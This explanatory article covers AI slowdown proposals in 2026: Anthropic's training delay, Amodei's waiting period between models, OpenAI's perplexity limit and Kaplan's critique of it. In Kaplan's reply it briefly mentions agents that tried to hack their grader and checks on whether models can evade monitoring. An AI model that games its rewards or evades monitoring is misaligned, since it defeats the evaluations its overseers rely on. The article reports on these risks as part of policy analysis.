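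On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend.

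Even a company interested only in profit would have reason to do part of this work. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the model's weights and get the model without paying to train it.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed a deadline and was presenting this as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to the company, quotes one of them. It also reports that in late October Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and had given protection against theft as the reason. So Anthropic did not invent a safety reason at the end of November, though this doesn't prove that the training would otherwise have started on time.

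The delay probably did little to slow AI. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while they wait, so the January run will start from a better design.

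The companies are also working faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

### What the other developers did

Google did not slow its releases. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, expressed support for Amodei's September essay, but the company released four versions of its new model, Gemini 4, between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

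Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a joint slowdown and told the laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted Meta with OpenAI.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development, and Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one.

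Chinese developers published new flagship models almost every month of 2026. Moonshot AI, one of these developers, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 with downloadable weights. Freedom Bunker reported that the model scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index, a ranking of AI models.

If a rival were 13 weeks behind Anthropic and kept up its pace, a six-week delay to Anthropic's next release would cut the gap to about seven weeks. But a delay in training would not necessarily delay the release, because Anthropic could shorten the later stages of training or use more chips. It also had new products to sell in the meantime, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

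Rankings of released models may also understate the American lead. Freedom Bunker reports that people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic say both companies have far more capable unreleased models. Amodei put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and said American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

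OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, even though neither persuaded a competitor to match its pause. Their rivals' behavior supports one part of the economic argument, that no firm can make the others stop.

### Amodei's proposed speed limit

In September Amodei asked for outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His answer to Patel's question about what a pause would be for was that one or two extra years would now greatly reduce the risk.

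He also said some forms of coordination would need government support, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. Zuckerberg's remark about a cartel points to the same problem, which a law requiring every company to slow down would solve.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

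The proposal's most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement.

Waiting between models matters more as AI research speeds up. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The first ten models would take less than 18 months. If everyone had to wait three months after each model before starting the next, the same ten would take about 45 months. The wait is shorter than the building time at first, but much longer by the tenth model.

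Companies would keep working with their older models during the wait, so progress would be delayed by less than the wait itself. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid improvement, Lifland would expect delays of about two and four weeks respectively. The 14-day rule could therefore slow AI more than the widely reported six-week delay.

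### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. They wanted shared standards so that a cautious company would not fall behind a careless one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

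Such limits need something that every company can measure. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model works through a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of *N* tokens, with *p* as the probability given to each correct token, the usual formula is:

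log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests its models on text kept out of their training.

By its figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while its latest models are below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45%. Over these seemingly small steps, the models went from little more than fluent conversation to what Pachocki describes as transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

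He concluded that developers should agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI much better. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses he admitted. Companies test their models on different texts, for example, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Training a model to reason step by step also makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

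Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused on the last of these weaknesses in a reply on December 4. He compared each model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
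|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. o3's advantage comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although it came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

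Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. With badly designed rewards, this kind of training can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. The agents that tried to hack their grader in July are an example. He preferred to combine tests of finished models with outside auditors, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successor.

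A limit on computing power might also miss some very capable models if it were set high enough to spare ordinary products. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and many with far fewer.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Altman and Brockman wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures. That decision is also slight evidence about incentives, because the figures show competitors how far OpenAI has got. Both companies want rules that would bind their rivals, but in early December they had not agreed on what those rules should measure.

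### Critics who found the proposals too weak or self-serving

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to approving models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Mowshowitz supported testing and audits, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubted that they would have any real force.

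Other critics accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from newcomers. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state newspaper Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Romero also notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale.

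The waiting period would be hardest on the leading company, even though common rules tend to help whoever is ahead by preserving the existing order. The wait applies to a new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a company that is catching up might not have to wait. If the leader is three months ahead and has to wait three months before using its best model for research, it loses much of the benefit of having built that model first.

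Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI made a stronger accusation, because it concerns what Anthropic has done. He praised Amodei's essay but said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei, however, wrote in his essay that states should be free to adopt stronger protections, and he promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. His critics can check whether he keeps that promise by watching which bills Anthropic's lobbyists support.

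### Why six weeks is not a halt

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it applies to a pause that China does not join. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

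The slowdowns of 2026 contradict the strongest form of the economic argument, that no firm will stop any work while its rivals continue. They are much weaker evidence that a halt to AI research was possible, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only part of their work, kept selling their products and expected to resume.

A longer halt also costs a company more. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and Bullock calls it a "trillion-dollar company". This estimate assumes that it is worth $1 trillion, that a halt delays all its future profits by the length of the halt, and that investors discount the future at 10% a year. A six-week halt would then cost about 1.1% of the company's value, or $11 billion, and a ten-year halt about 61%, or more than $600 billion.

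Both figures leave out continued sales of the company's existing models, which would reduce the loss, and customers lost to rivals, which would increase it. Kurzweil's phrase "economic suicide" might describe the ten-year delay if Anthropic stopped alone, but clearly not the six-week one.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30 after the announcement, according to WPXI. But anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer one. Extending the delay in January would be a harder test of the company's restraint, because investors are not expecting Amodei to do so and a rival may have taken the lead by then.
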